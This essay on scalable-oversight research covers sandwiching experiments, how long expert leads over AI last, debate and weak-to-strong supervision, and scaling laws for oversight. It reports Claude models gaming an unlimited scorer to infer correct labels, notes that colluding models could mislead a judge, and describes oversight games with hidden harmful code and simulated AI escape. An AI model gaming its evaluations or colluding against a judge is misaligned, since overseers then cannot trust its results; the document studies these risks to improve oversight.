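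The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best model, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored 51% on the same test through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs in a mode that lets it reason for longer.

On these figures, radiology met both conditions for sandwiching, with trainees as the non-experts. The experts' lead of at least 26 points over the models is convincing, but the model's 6-point lead over trainees in the web test is not, because the margin of error with only 50 cases is about 15 points. The trainees' score of 45% is also in doubt, because their results by type of scan (57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays) average 56%. If 56% is correct, Gemini 3.0 Pro only matched them. Laypeople would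 be a safer choice of non-experts because few could name a rare disease from a scan, but neither test included them.

By July 2026, the gap between models and experts had also narrowed. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, RadLE 2.0 compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 new and old cases, and the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, was right nearly as often as the radiologists.

 

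The radiologists kept a clear lead only on the main score, with 989 points out of 2,000 against 758 for Claude Fable 5. This score adds points for confident right answers, deducts as many for equally confident wrong ones, and gives zero for "I don't know".

Oversight could recover some of that lead without anyone making a better diagnosis. Suppose a model answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 110 right. At 10 points per case, it gains 1,100 points and loses 900, netting 200. An overseer who replaced half of the 90 wrong answers with "I don't know" would add 450 points. The overseer would have to tell which answers are wrong, but a simple rule might work just as well, such as withholding any answer that changes when the model rereads the scan. A team should try such rules first.

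### Inspecting factory products

In factory inspection, the novice gap is harder to find. Jiang and colleagues wrote 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 photographs of products, from circuit boards to packaged goods, and compared models with experts and ordinary people. *ADClaw* (2026) adds results for GPT-5-mini.

| Accuracy (%) | Experts | Ordinary people | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
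| Whether there is a defect | 95.2 | 86.9 | 68.6 | 64.1 |
| Where it is | 92.3 | 85.6 | 55.6 | 69.1 |
| What type it is | 75.0 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 67.4 |
| What it looks like | 83.3 | 71.3 | 73.2 | 79.0 |
| What effect it will have | 94.2 | 81.5 | 83.4 | 86.7 |
| What the product is | 86.1 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 94.0 |
| Details of the product | 80.4 | 69.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

Ordinary people are far better than either model at spotting defects, so they could do that part of the job themselves. GPT-5-mini scores between ordinary people and experts on the type, appearance and effect of a defect, but each time it is less than six points from at least one of the two groups.

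Training has already closed some of these gaps. *AD-Copilot* (2026), a model built for inspection, matches the experts at naming the type of defect and beats them at describing it. *InspectorGPT* (2026) scores 88.3% on the effects of defects, about six points below the experts, but only 73.9% on whether a defect is present, well below ordinary people.

The questions may also distort the expert scores. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote most of the material from photographs on which the researchers had highlighted the defect. Then 26 people removed poor questions. An expert who lost points on describing a defect may have disagreed with GPT-4V's wording. This matters less for questions about whether a defect is present, because those answers come from the original image labels.

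Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, studied how experts supervise an inspection model. Workers at a Siemens factory each checked 200 photographs of electronic products with the help of the model's quality score. Half of them also saw a heatmap showing where the model had located a possible defect. Workers with the heatmap had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on sound products and accuracy on defective ones) of 96.3%, compared with 88.6% for workers without it and 95.6% for the model alone. With the heatmap, workers overruled 97% of the model's wrong predictions and accepted nearly 99% of its correct ones.

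The same method worked less well for 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, while the model alone scored 82.2%. With the heatmaps, they accepted more of the model's correct predictions but overruled only 51% of its wrong ones, compared with 58% without heatmaps. One likely reason for the difference is that the factory workers could compare the highlighted part with a photograph of a faultless product, whereas a radiologist has no healthy image of the same patient. Neither experiment had a group working without the model, so they don't show whether the experts would have outperformed it on their own.

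### Scoring experts who cannot give reasons

*FindTheFlaws* credited judges for naming an error only if their description matched the experts'. That doesn't work when an expert can see that something is wrong but can't say what. Pressing the expert for a reason may produce one that played no part in the verdict. It is safer to ask for a verdict, a confidence level and a mark on the image where the problem seems to be. Other people can then check the marked spot.

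One way to find out how far to trust such verdicts is to show experts some items twice without telling them. Suppose an expert makes random slips on a share *e* of two-way verdicts, independently each time. The chance that the two verdicts match is

> *r* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

An expert who gives the same verdict on 90% of repeated items slips on about 5% of verdicts, and one who does so on 80% slips on about 11%. Experts who remember an item look more consistent than they are, so the team should wait a few weeks before repeating it, or mirror the image if its orientation doesn't matter.

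Repeat ratings also help explain disagreements between experts. If two experts each err on 5% of verdicts and share the same standard, they should agree about 90% of the time. If they agree only 70% of the time, they are probably judging by different standards, and the team should settle what the question means before collecting more verdicts.

Experts need to reach these verdicts independently. RSNA Benchmarks, an open initiative for testing radiology AI, describes a set of 200 chest X-ray studies that 17 radiologists verified, with at least three independent confirmations per study. But GPT-4o had extracted the labels first. People may be more likely to accept an existing label than to choose the same one themselves, so a team should hide earlier labels from at least some of its experts.

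Experts who judge consistently and agree with each other can still share a mistaken belief. Only a physical outcome can reveal this, and it has to test what the experts were asked to judge. For instance, breaking a weld shows whether it was strong, but not whether a customer would accept its appearance.

### An experiment on judging welds

For *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Welding?*, Khvatskii, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 95 photographs of welds from shop floors and training centres and 58 from the internet. One welding expert judged whether each weld was acceptable for recreational vehicles and boats, for aircraft, and for farm equipment. The table compares GPT-4o's verdicts on the shop-floor photographs with a rule that rejects every weld. The percentages are derived from the paper's reported precision and recall.

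| Use | Welds the expert accepted | GPT-4o agreed with the expert | Rejecting every weld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and boats | 43 of 95 | 67% | 55% |
| Aircraft | 12 of 95 | 89% | 87% |
| Farm equipment | 26 of 95 | 61% | 73% |

GPT-4o is several generations old, so a current model may do much better. The larger problem is that nobody knows how often the expert was right. In the shop-floor photographs, the expert accepted fewer welds for farm equipment than for vehicles and boats, but in the internet photographs the expert accepted more. The two sets may show different kinds of weld, or the expert's standard may have shifted. Destructive testing would provide a reference that does not depend on the expert.

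To set up such an experiment, a team could ask 20 welders, from apprentices to professionals, to make ten joints each in steel plate of the same thickness. The welders would follow the normal procedure for some joints. For others, they would use too little current, move too fast or leave oil on the metal, aiming for about half of the joints to be faulty. The team would photograph both sides of each joint under the same light, with a ruler in the frame and no writing on the metal. Khvatskii and colleagues had to discard 26 images because of annotations such as "CRACK".

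A laboratory that has not seen anyone's verdicts then cuts strips across each weld and bends them. The weld fails if any strip develops a crack longer than a limit set in advance. The photographs should show only the stretch of weld that the laboratory tests, because otherwise an inspector could correctly spot a flaw that the test misses.

In the screening test, five welding inspectors, ten people who have never welded and the model all predict whether a weld will pass the bend test. The inspectors see 30 of the 200 photographs twice. Their 1,150 verdicts take about 38 hours at two minutes per photograph, far less time than judging professional work would take. Making and breaking the welds would probably cost more than the inspectors' time. The team should calculate margins of error by welder as well as by weld, because welds by the same person tend to have similar faults.

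The design could fail because a smooth surface can hide metal that never fused underneath. A pilot with 40 extra welds would show how serious this is. The inspectors would judge each weld first from the photographs and later with the weld in their hands. If they do well only with the weld in hand, the team needs better images. If they do badly both times, the team should switch to faults that show on the surface, or give everyone a recording of the welding current and voltage.

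If both gaps are clear, a new group of people who have never welded supervises the model. In one version, the model marks the spot it rates weakest and argues both that the weld will pass and that it will fail. The overseer then decides. The team compares the overseers' balanced accuracy with the model's, and counts how many of the model's wrong verdicts the overseers corrected and how many of its correct ones they changed to wrong ones. If overseers get a photograph of a sound weld for comparison, as the Siemens workers did with their products, the unaided non-experts in the screening test should get one too.

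The bend test provides the score, but the experiment still needs the inspectors' verdicts to show which of the model's mistakes someone could have caught from the photographs and which came from faults the photographs don't show.

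## How long an expert lead lasts

The weld experiment could easily take most of a year, and a model released in the meantime might judge welds as well as the inspectors do. Before a team commits to a domain, it therefore needs a rough idea of how long experts will stay ahead. Recent leads have lasted from a few weeks to about four years.

### Dating a lead

The length of an expert lead is measured here from the first fair comparison, when experts and the best available model do the same task under similar conditions, to the crossing, when experts are no longer clearly ahead. Experts usually led for years before anyone measured it, so this method understates how long the lead lasted in total. This doesn't matter here, because the team only needs to know how much time remains once it has measured a gap.

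If an expert lead has not ended, only its minimum length is known. When freelancers are still ahead after nine months, the team records their lead as "9+ months". Medical researchers record survival times the same way for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Leaving out unfinished leads would make the estimate of how long leads last too short, because the longest leads are the most likely to be unfinished.

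| Test | People compared with models | First comparison | Later comparison | Life of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Experts (estimated score) | 2020: people 90%, model 44% | Late 2024: model 92% | About 4 years |
| GPQA | Experts | Late 2023: people 65%, model 39% | 2026: model about 94% | About 10 months |
| Forecasting | Experts | Mid-2024: people ahead by 11 points | Summer 2026: people ahead by 0.3 points | 1 to 2 years |
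| Judging Lojban explanations | One expert | March 2025: expert ahead by 16 points | April 2025: about level | Under 1 month |
| Remote Labor Index | Experts (100% by definition) | October 2025: model 2.5% | July 2026: model 15.8% | 9+ months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Ordinary people | March 2026: people 100%, models below 1% | September 2026: model 99.9% | About 6 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No measured human score | Early 2025: model 8% | September 2026: model 65% | Unknown |
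| Historical ciphers | No matched comparison | None | Since mid-September 2026: most of one list solved | Unknown |

GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite spending over half an hour per question with full web access. GPT-4 got 39%, so in late 2023 it was far behind the experts and only slightly ahead of the non-experts. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* puts the leading model's score in 2026 at roughly 94%, and OpenAI reports 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

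OpenAI's figure is for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The experts' 65% is for the full set, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. A better date for when models overtook experts is September 2024. OpenAI reported then that its o1 model outscored experts with doctorates whom it had recruited to answer the Diamond questions.

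ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize launched it on 25 March 2026. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at the time. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the human figure of 100% means that at least two of about ten members of the public beat each game, so it doesn't describe a typical person. ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games show 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. The players weren't chosen for their skill at puzzles, so the test doesn't measure an expert gap.

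The scoring also makes the models' progress look more sudden than it was. A model's score on a level depends on the square of its efficiency relative to people, so a model that needs three times as many actions as people do gets about 11% rather than 33%. Elicitation also affected scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it had to carry information forward in written notes, and 99.9% when the setup also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

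A domain is usable for sandwiching only after the model overtakes non-experts and before it overtakes experts. On ARC-AGI-3, models were worse than ordinary people in March, but six months later the best model used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. When models improve this quickly, the usable period can begin and end before a team has recruited anyone.

Nobody can say when AI models passed, or will pass, human experts on Humanity's Last Exam, because there is no expert score to compare them with. The exam contains 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, and the organisers rejected any question that leading models could already answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the models' low scores as a significant gap from human experts, but this is inferred from questions chosen because models failed them, and no separate group of specialists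 took the test. *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 8% in early 2025 to 38.3% in January 2026. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0% with tools, and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%. Specialists who had not written the questions might score higher or lower than these models in their own fields.

Forecasting has the best record of an expert lead over time, because Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has repeatedly matched professional forecasters against AI systems on new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' average lead per question over a team of the ten best systems:

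| Season | Professionals' lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The professionals' last statistically significant win was in the second quarter of 2025, so AI systems overtook them sometime between then and spring 2026. Some of the professionals may still be better than any AI system, since four of the ten ranked above every individual system in the summer.

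### Estimating the time left

If leads end at a constant rate, their average life is the total time that all of them were under observation, divided by the number that ended. Take the four expert leads first measured since late 2023, and count forecasting as 18 months:

> (10 + 18 + 1 + 9) months / 3 endings ≈ 13 months

Leaving out the freelance projects, the only one of the four leads that experts still hold, would lower the estimate below 10 months. Including MMLU would raise it to about 22 months, but MMLU's expert score is partly guesswork.

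If leads last 13 months on average, one has about a 50% chance of ending during a nine-month study. But that average is based on only three leads ending, and its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 61 months, so the chance could be anywhere from 14% to 88%. The tests are also well known and public, so developers may target them, and a lead in a private niche might last longer.

While experts still lead, the team can estimate how long the lead will last by extending the trend in the model's scores, but the estimate depends heavily on how the trend is extended. On the freelance projects, the best model's score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months. Suppose evaluators would accept a second freelancer's work 60% of the time. The model would take about 30 more months to match that rate if its score keeps rising by the same number of points each month, but only about nine if its odds of success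 keep multiplying at the same rate. Scores often rise slowly at first and then quickly, so the shorter estimate is safer for planning.

Extrapolating from a short trend can even get the direction wrong. In forecasting, the professionals' lead over AI more than doubled between late 2024 and mid-2025, then almost disappeared within a year. Longer trends gave better predictions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) notes that people extending trend lines had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters on the institute's own benchmark.

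### What speeds or slows the closing of a gap

Experts lose their lead faster when a computer can check the answers. Developers can then train a model on millions of attempts without paying anyone to judge them, and users can let the model keep trying until an answer passes the check. For example, OpenAI tests its models on converting printed sheet music for string quartets into digital notation, and a program can count the mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 out of 1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84.

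Written sources help as well. GPQA's answers are hard to look up, but the science behind them is in textbooks and papers.

Commercial value gives developers a reason to collect data and build specialised systems. Alexander describes meeting a founder who said that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Computer-aided design, which includes the 3D models and technical drawings that looked like the most promising professional niche, is also valuable. On BenchCAD, a test of such work, OpenAI reports 67.5% for Claude Fable 5 (the leader on the freelance projects in July), 84.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra. A benchmark with automatic scoring leaves out much of what a client wants, but a team interested in this niche should start by testing the newest models.

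Once a test is public, models can catch up with experts on it without catching up in the domain. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen these flaws during training, so it built a version from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of the drop may be because the new flaws are harder to exploit.

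AI models catch up with experts more slowly where feedback is scarce, for instance because outcomes take years, experts disagree or the records are private. But scarce feedback doesn't guarantee a lasting lead. Professional forecasters lost most of their advantage even though forecasting questions are new each season and can take months to resolve.

The gap can also shrink because the experts get worse. *The oversight paradox* argues that people keep their expertise through practice and lose it when they mainly check an AI system's work. A lawyer who has reviewed AI drafts for two years may be worse at noticing what a contract leaves out than one who still writes contracts. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but the possibility is a reason to recruit experts who regularly work without AI.

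### Whether obscurity protects a domain

The recent wave of solved ciphers is a good test of whether experts keep their lead in subjects too obscure for AI companies to bother with, because few subjects have less commercial value than old coded letters.

The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes a letter in an online archive, written in 1809 to one of Napoleon's generals. Carter Church, an AI engineer, decoded it in six hours with GPT-6 Astra and needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period. Older methods could have broken it, but they might have taken weeks, and historians had more important things to do. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a well-known list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September.

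These results don't show that experts lost a lead, because nobody had given human code-breakers and a model the same ciphers and the same amount of time. Many of the ciphers had stayed unsolved because people neglected them, whereas a model can work on a dull problem for hours at little cost.

Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because less relevant data is available. But missing data also hampers human experts, and it can leave an experiment without a reference answer. Schneier (2026) reported in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, after what Vals AI describes as months of failed attempts with other models. One of Schneier's readers linked to a claimed refutation, and the solution remains disputed. If a coded text is very short, several readings may fit it equally well, and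 then no expert can be certain which is right.

Humanity's Last Exam supports the same conclusion. Its questions cover subjects such as hummingbird tendons and ancient Palmyrene inscriptions, yet the best score rose by 57 points in less than two years. Experts in an obscure domain keep their lead only when they have information that models can't get, such as experience from breaking thousands of welds. The source of the experts' knowledge is therefore a better criterion for choosing a domain than how few people share it.

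### Forecasts of expert-level AI

Some forecasters think nearly every expert lead may disappear soon. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The group's biggest single reason was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

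Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Such systems could then help build AI that outperforms experts in other fields.

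Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disagrees with that last step. METR's evidence concerns AI research, and progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. Tadepalli also thinks extra computing power for experiments may explain about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as help from AI does. A survey of OpenAI's researchers implies that AI speeds up their work by a factor of about 1.3, far below the factor of 7 Tadepalli had used in an earlier analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position in between, putting the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

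Forecasts of AI progress change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the previous forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred.

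A team doesn't have to settle this disagreement. The forecast covers virtually all tasks, and most expert leads would end before the last few do, so accepting it implies at least a 35 to 65% chance that experts lose their lead in a typical domain by the end of 2027. If Tadepalli is right, leads are most likely to last in fields where data is slow to collect, while leads in fields with checkable answers would still be at risk.

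### Fitting a study into the time available

Suppose experts lead by 20 points today and their lead shrinks by 2 points a month. The team needs two months to recruit people, three to run a pilot and four to collect data.

> gap left = 20 − (2 × 9) = 2 points

If the team always uses the newest model, the first overseers work with a gap of 10 points and the last with a gap of 2, so their results are hard to combine. Measuring a 2-point gap to within one point would take thousands of items, even with paired scores. A one-point error in the overseers' score would also shift the recovered share of the gap by 50 percentage points, compared with 5 when the gap was 20 points.

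To have 10 points left at the end, the team would need to start with a gap of 28 points or finish in five months. It can save time by recruiting overseers while the experts are still piloting the items. It can also prepare a second domain as a backup. If each domain has a 50% chance of lasting until the end and the two are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one will last. The chance is usually lower because one new model can close both gaps at once, so the backup should depend on a different skill.

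Real gaps tend to close in steps, when a company releases a new model. In Lojban, for example, one new version of o3 closed nearly all of the expert's 16-point lead. The team should therefore measure the gap again just before the main run and stop if it is below a minimum set in advance. This takes little extra work if the experts have already answered a reserve batch of items, since the team then only has to rerun the model on them.

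The team should use one dated model version throughout the main run, rather than a name that the provider may switch to a newer model. It should also record the prompts, tools and settings, and ask the provider how long that version will remain available. If overseers only judge finished answers, the team can generate all the answers on one day and store them. In the example above, keeping the starting version would preserve the 20-point gap for all nine months, though by the end the experiment would be testing oversight of an older model.

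The team should keep the items and the experts' answers and corrections private until the study is over. Every test of a commercial model sends the items to the company that runs it, so the team should divide them into sealed batches and open each one only when needed. Some providers offer further protection, such as OpenAI's zero data retention for eligible customers. When the team publishes, it can release some of the items and keep the rest for later tests, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did. Keeping items private doesn't stop models from getting better at the task, though, as the linguistics olympiad showed.

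## Keeping a gap open by limiting the overseer or the model

If there is no domain where experts outperform the model and the model outperforms non-experts, a team can create that order by limiting the overseers or the model. It can give the overseers less time, hide a document from them or replace them with a weaker model. It can also have the overseers supervise an older or smaller model. Unlike a natural expert lead, this gap doesn't disappear when a company releases a new model. But an overseer restricted in these ways may fail differently from a person overseeing a model that knows more, so results from each setup support only some conclusions.

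### Limiting the overseer's time

A time limit lets the same people serve as experts on some items and as non-experts on others. Suppose a model judges 75% of engineering drawings correctly, while engineers judge 60% correctly in three minutes and 90% in an hour. The engineers would be less accurate than the model under the three-minute limit but more accurate when given an hour. The 2022 QuALITY experiment used this method with a five-minute limit.

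A time limit has to leave the overseer enough time to use the oversight method. The debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) averaged about 1,000 words. Reading one takes around four minutes, so a five-minute limit would leave about a minute to think.

Time pressure is realistic, because people who approve AI-written code or reports rarely check every line. But a hurried engineer still knows what a bad joint looks like. If an oversight method marks the weakest joint on the drawing, the engineer may see the fault at once, while a novice sees nothing wrong. An experiment with hurried experts can therefore show that a method directs attention to the right place, but not that people can judge work they don't understand.

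### Hiding a document from the overseer

Michael and colleagues instead had judges answer questions about science fiction stories, each about 6,000 tokens long, without letting them read the stories. In a debate, two people who had the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations, which together revealed at most about 1.8% of the story per round. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single person, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the debaters, who stood in for a future model, were students from New York University's debate team.

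Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. They were very unlikely to know the answers beforehand, since they began 91% of the debates with between 45% and 55% confidence in either option. When GPT-4 did the arguing instead, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions from the same dataset before human and model judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the design to nine sets of questions and used only weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy in all three studies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who use AI at work are usually in the consultancy position, because they must decide whether to accept one model's answer. But real assistants are rarely wrong half the time,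 as the consultants in these studies are, so consultancy is an easy method to beat.

A harder test for debate is to beat the judge answering alone. When Kenton and colleagues hid the article from the judges, debate passed this test with every judge except the weakest, a small Google model called Gemma 7B. But every judge, including Gemma, did better when it read the article than when it didn't, even with a debate to help.

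That last result shows that hiding a document creates a gap in access to evidence, since the judges could understand the evidence once they saw it. A manager who relies on a model's account of 10,000 pages of records faces a similar gap. Experiments of this kind can show whether a method uncovers the relevant evidence, but they don't show what happens when the overseer has all the evidence and can't understand it.

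### Using a weaker model as the overseer

Samuel Bowman, who led the 2022 experiment, proposed replacing the human non-experts with a weaker language model and called this artificial sandwiching. Setting up an experiment with people usually takes several weeks, but a team can test a new idea on models within hours, repeat the test thousands of times, and use overseers of several strengths.

Bowman noted, though, that if the two models differ only in ability, the weaker one should always accept the stronger one's answer, which leaves nothing to oversee. Researchers therefore have to give the stronger model a reason to mislead, for example by telling it to argue for a wrong answer. This suits debate, but it is unclear how to do it for methods in which nobody argues for the wrong side.

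Kenton and colleagues also tested questions with no hidden article, where the judges' only disadvantage was being weaker models. The benefit of debate mostly disappeared, so testing only with hidden articles would have overstated it. Compared with answering alone, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 and made Gemma 7B worse. It also hurt Gemini Pro 1.5, but the debaters were the same model, so there was no capability gap.

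*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compared debate with a cooperative method called disagreement resolution. It used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The questions came from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects. In the debates, each model defended its first answer for up to five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the specific point on which their disagreement depended, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then read the conversation and chose an answer.

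| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge after separate arguments from both | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better of the two strong models, alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Debate did no better than choosing at random between the two models' answers. Disagreement resolution did better on average, but nearly all of its advantage came from the second pair of models. With the first pair, the judge did slightly better after reading arguments that the models had written separately. Always copying the better model would have worked best overall.

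The judge may also have done little overseeing. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The result therefore depends mainly on whether the right model persuades the wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 64% of the disputed questions, but after it talked to GPT-4o, the judges were right on only about 38%. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly looking for the truth. Two models trying to mislead the judge could simply agree on a wrong answer.

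### Training a stronger model with a weaker one

An overseer can also supply training data instead of judging answers one at a time. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model labels examples and a strong model trains on those labels. The hope is that the strong model ends up better than its teacher. Researchers measure this with

> performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

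where "student" is the strong model's score after training on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is its score after training on correct ones. This differs from the share recovered in a sandwiching experiment, which starts from the overseen model's own score. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered 0.5 of the gap. Nobody needs experts at the time of the experiment, because the data already come with correct labels.

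In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an attempt to have AI models do this research. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing findings and code through a forum. They recovered 97% in five days, using 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000.

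Many of their methods used the student's knowledge to find the teacher's mistakes. One kept only the half of the teacher's labels that best matched how the student already grouped similar examples, and recovered 0.75. Another trained first on the labels the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them, and recovered 0.68.

The best method also worked on two new tasks, recovering 0.94 of the gap in checking mathematics and 0.47 in checking code. The second method tested on these tasks recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the code results worse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, and the score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that they didn't bring out the larger model's judgement well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking for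 it.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, because the Claude models could submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest. Others changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct labels. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the results where it found cheating.

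A small model is also a questionable substitute for a human teacher. These methods work when the teacher's mistakes stand out to the student. A strong model trained on human writing has probably learned common human mistakes too, so those mistakes might not stand out in human labels. The study is good evidence that models can search for training methods quickly when there is a reliable score to improve, but whether the methods would work with human teachers is an open question.

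### Using an older or smaller overseen model

Limiting the overseen model lets researchers use real people as overseers and real experts as the reference. It can also reopen gaps between experts and models. In Lojban, for example, the expert was well ahead of the models of March 2025, and anyone who can still run those models can use that lead. Models with downloadable weights are the safest choice, because no company can withdraw them.

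The model must be recent enough to outperform novices. On GPQA, GPT-4 was far behind the experts but barely ahead of skilled people from other fields. A model released between late 2023 and September 2024, when o1 overtook the experts, would fit better.

A team can also weaken a current model by switching off its extended reasoning or its tools. The model keeps its fluent style, but it may make errors that it would never make in normal use. An older model's errors occur without such restrictions, though people may find them easier to notice.

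People who can supervise an old model may not be able to supervise a newer one that argues better and makes subtler mistakes. Similarly, a method that fails with a weak model may work with a stronger one. In the hidden-story experiment, debate had no advantage with GPT-4 as the debater but a clear one with skilled human debaters. Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the judges' errors in human debates to the honest debater missing an argument or a piece of evidence, which a stronger debater should do less often. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate. Before dropping a method that depends on the model's skill, researchers should therefore try it again with a newer model.

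### How oversight changes with the size of the gap

Each of these experiments tests oversight at only one or a few sizes of gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how the chance of success changes as the gap grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins:

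> chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((model's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Two players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of games.

They gave each model a general rating, taken from a public website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They also gave it two ratings for each oversight game, one as the overseer and one as the opponent trying to get past the overseer. They assumed a model's rating in a game stays flat until the model is good enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when further ability no longer helps.

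Engels and colleagues tested four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer through discussion. In the debate game, a judge has to pick the debater who is telling the truth. In the code game, the overseer looks for a harmful change hidden in computer code, and in the last game it tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis. Judges in the debate game got better as their general ability increased, while debaters hardly did, which is encouraging. In the code game, the opponent gained more from extra ability than the overseer did. Stronger models' changed code was more likely to work, though they didn't hide the changes better.

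From the fitted lines, they calculated how often oversight would succeed when the model's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's. The overseer may also supervise in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages with an 80% chance each give 64% overall. With the best number of stages, the estimates were:

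| Game | Chance of success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
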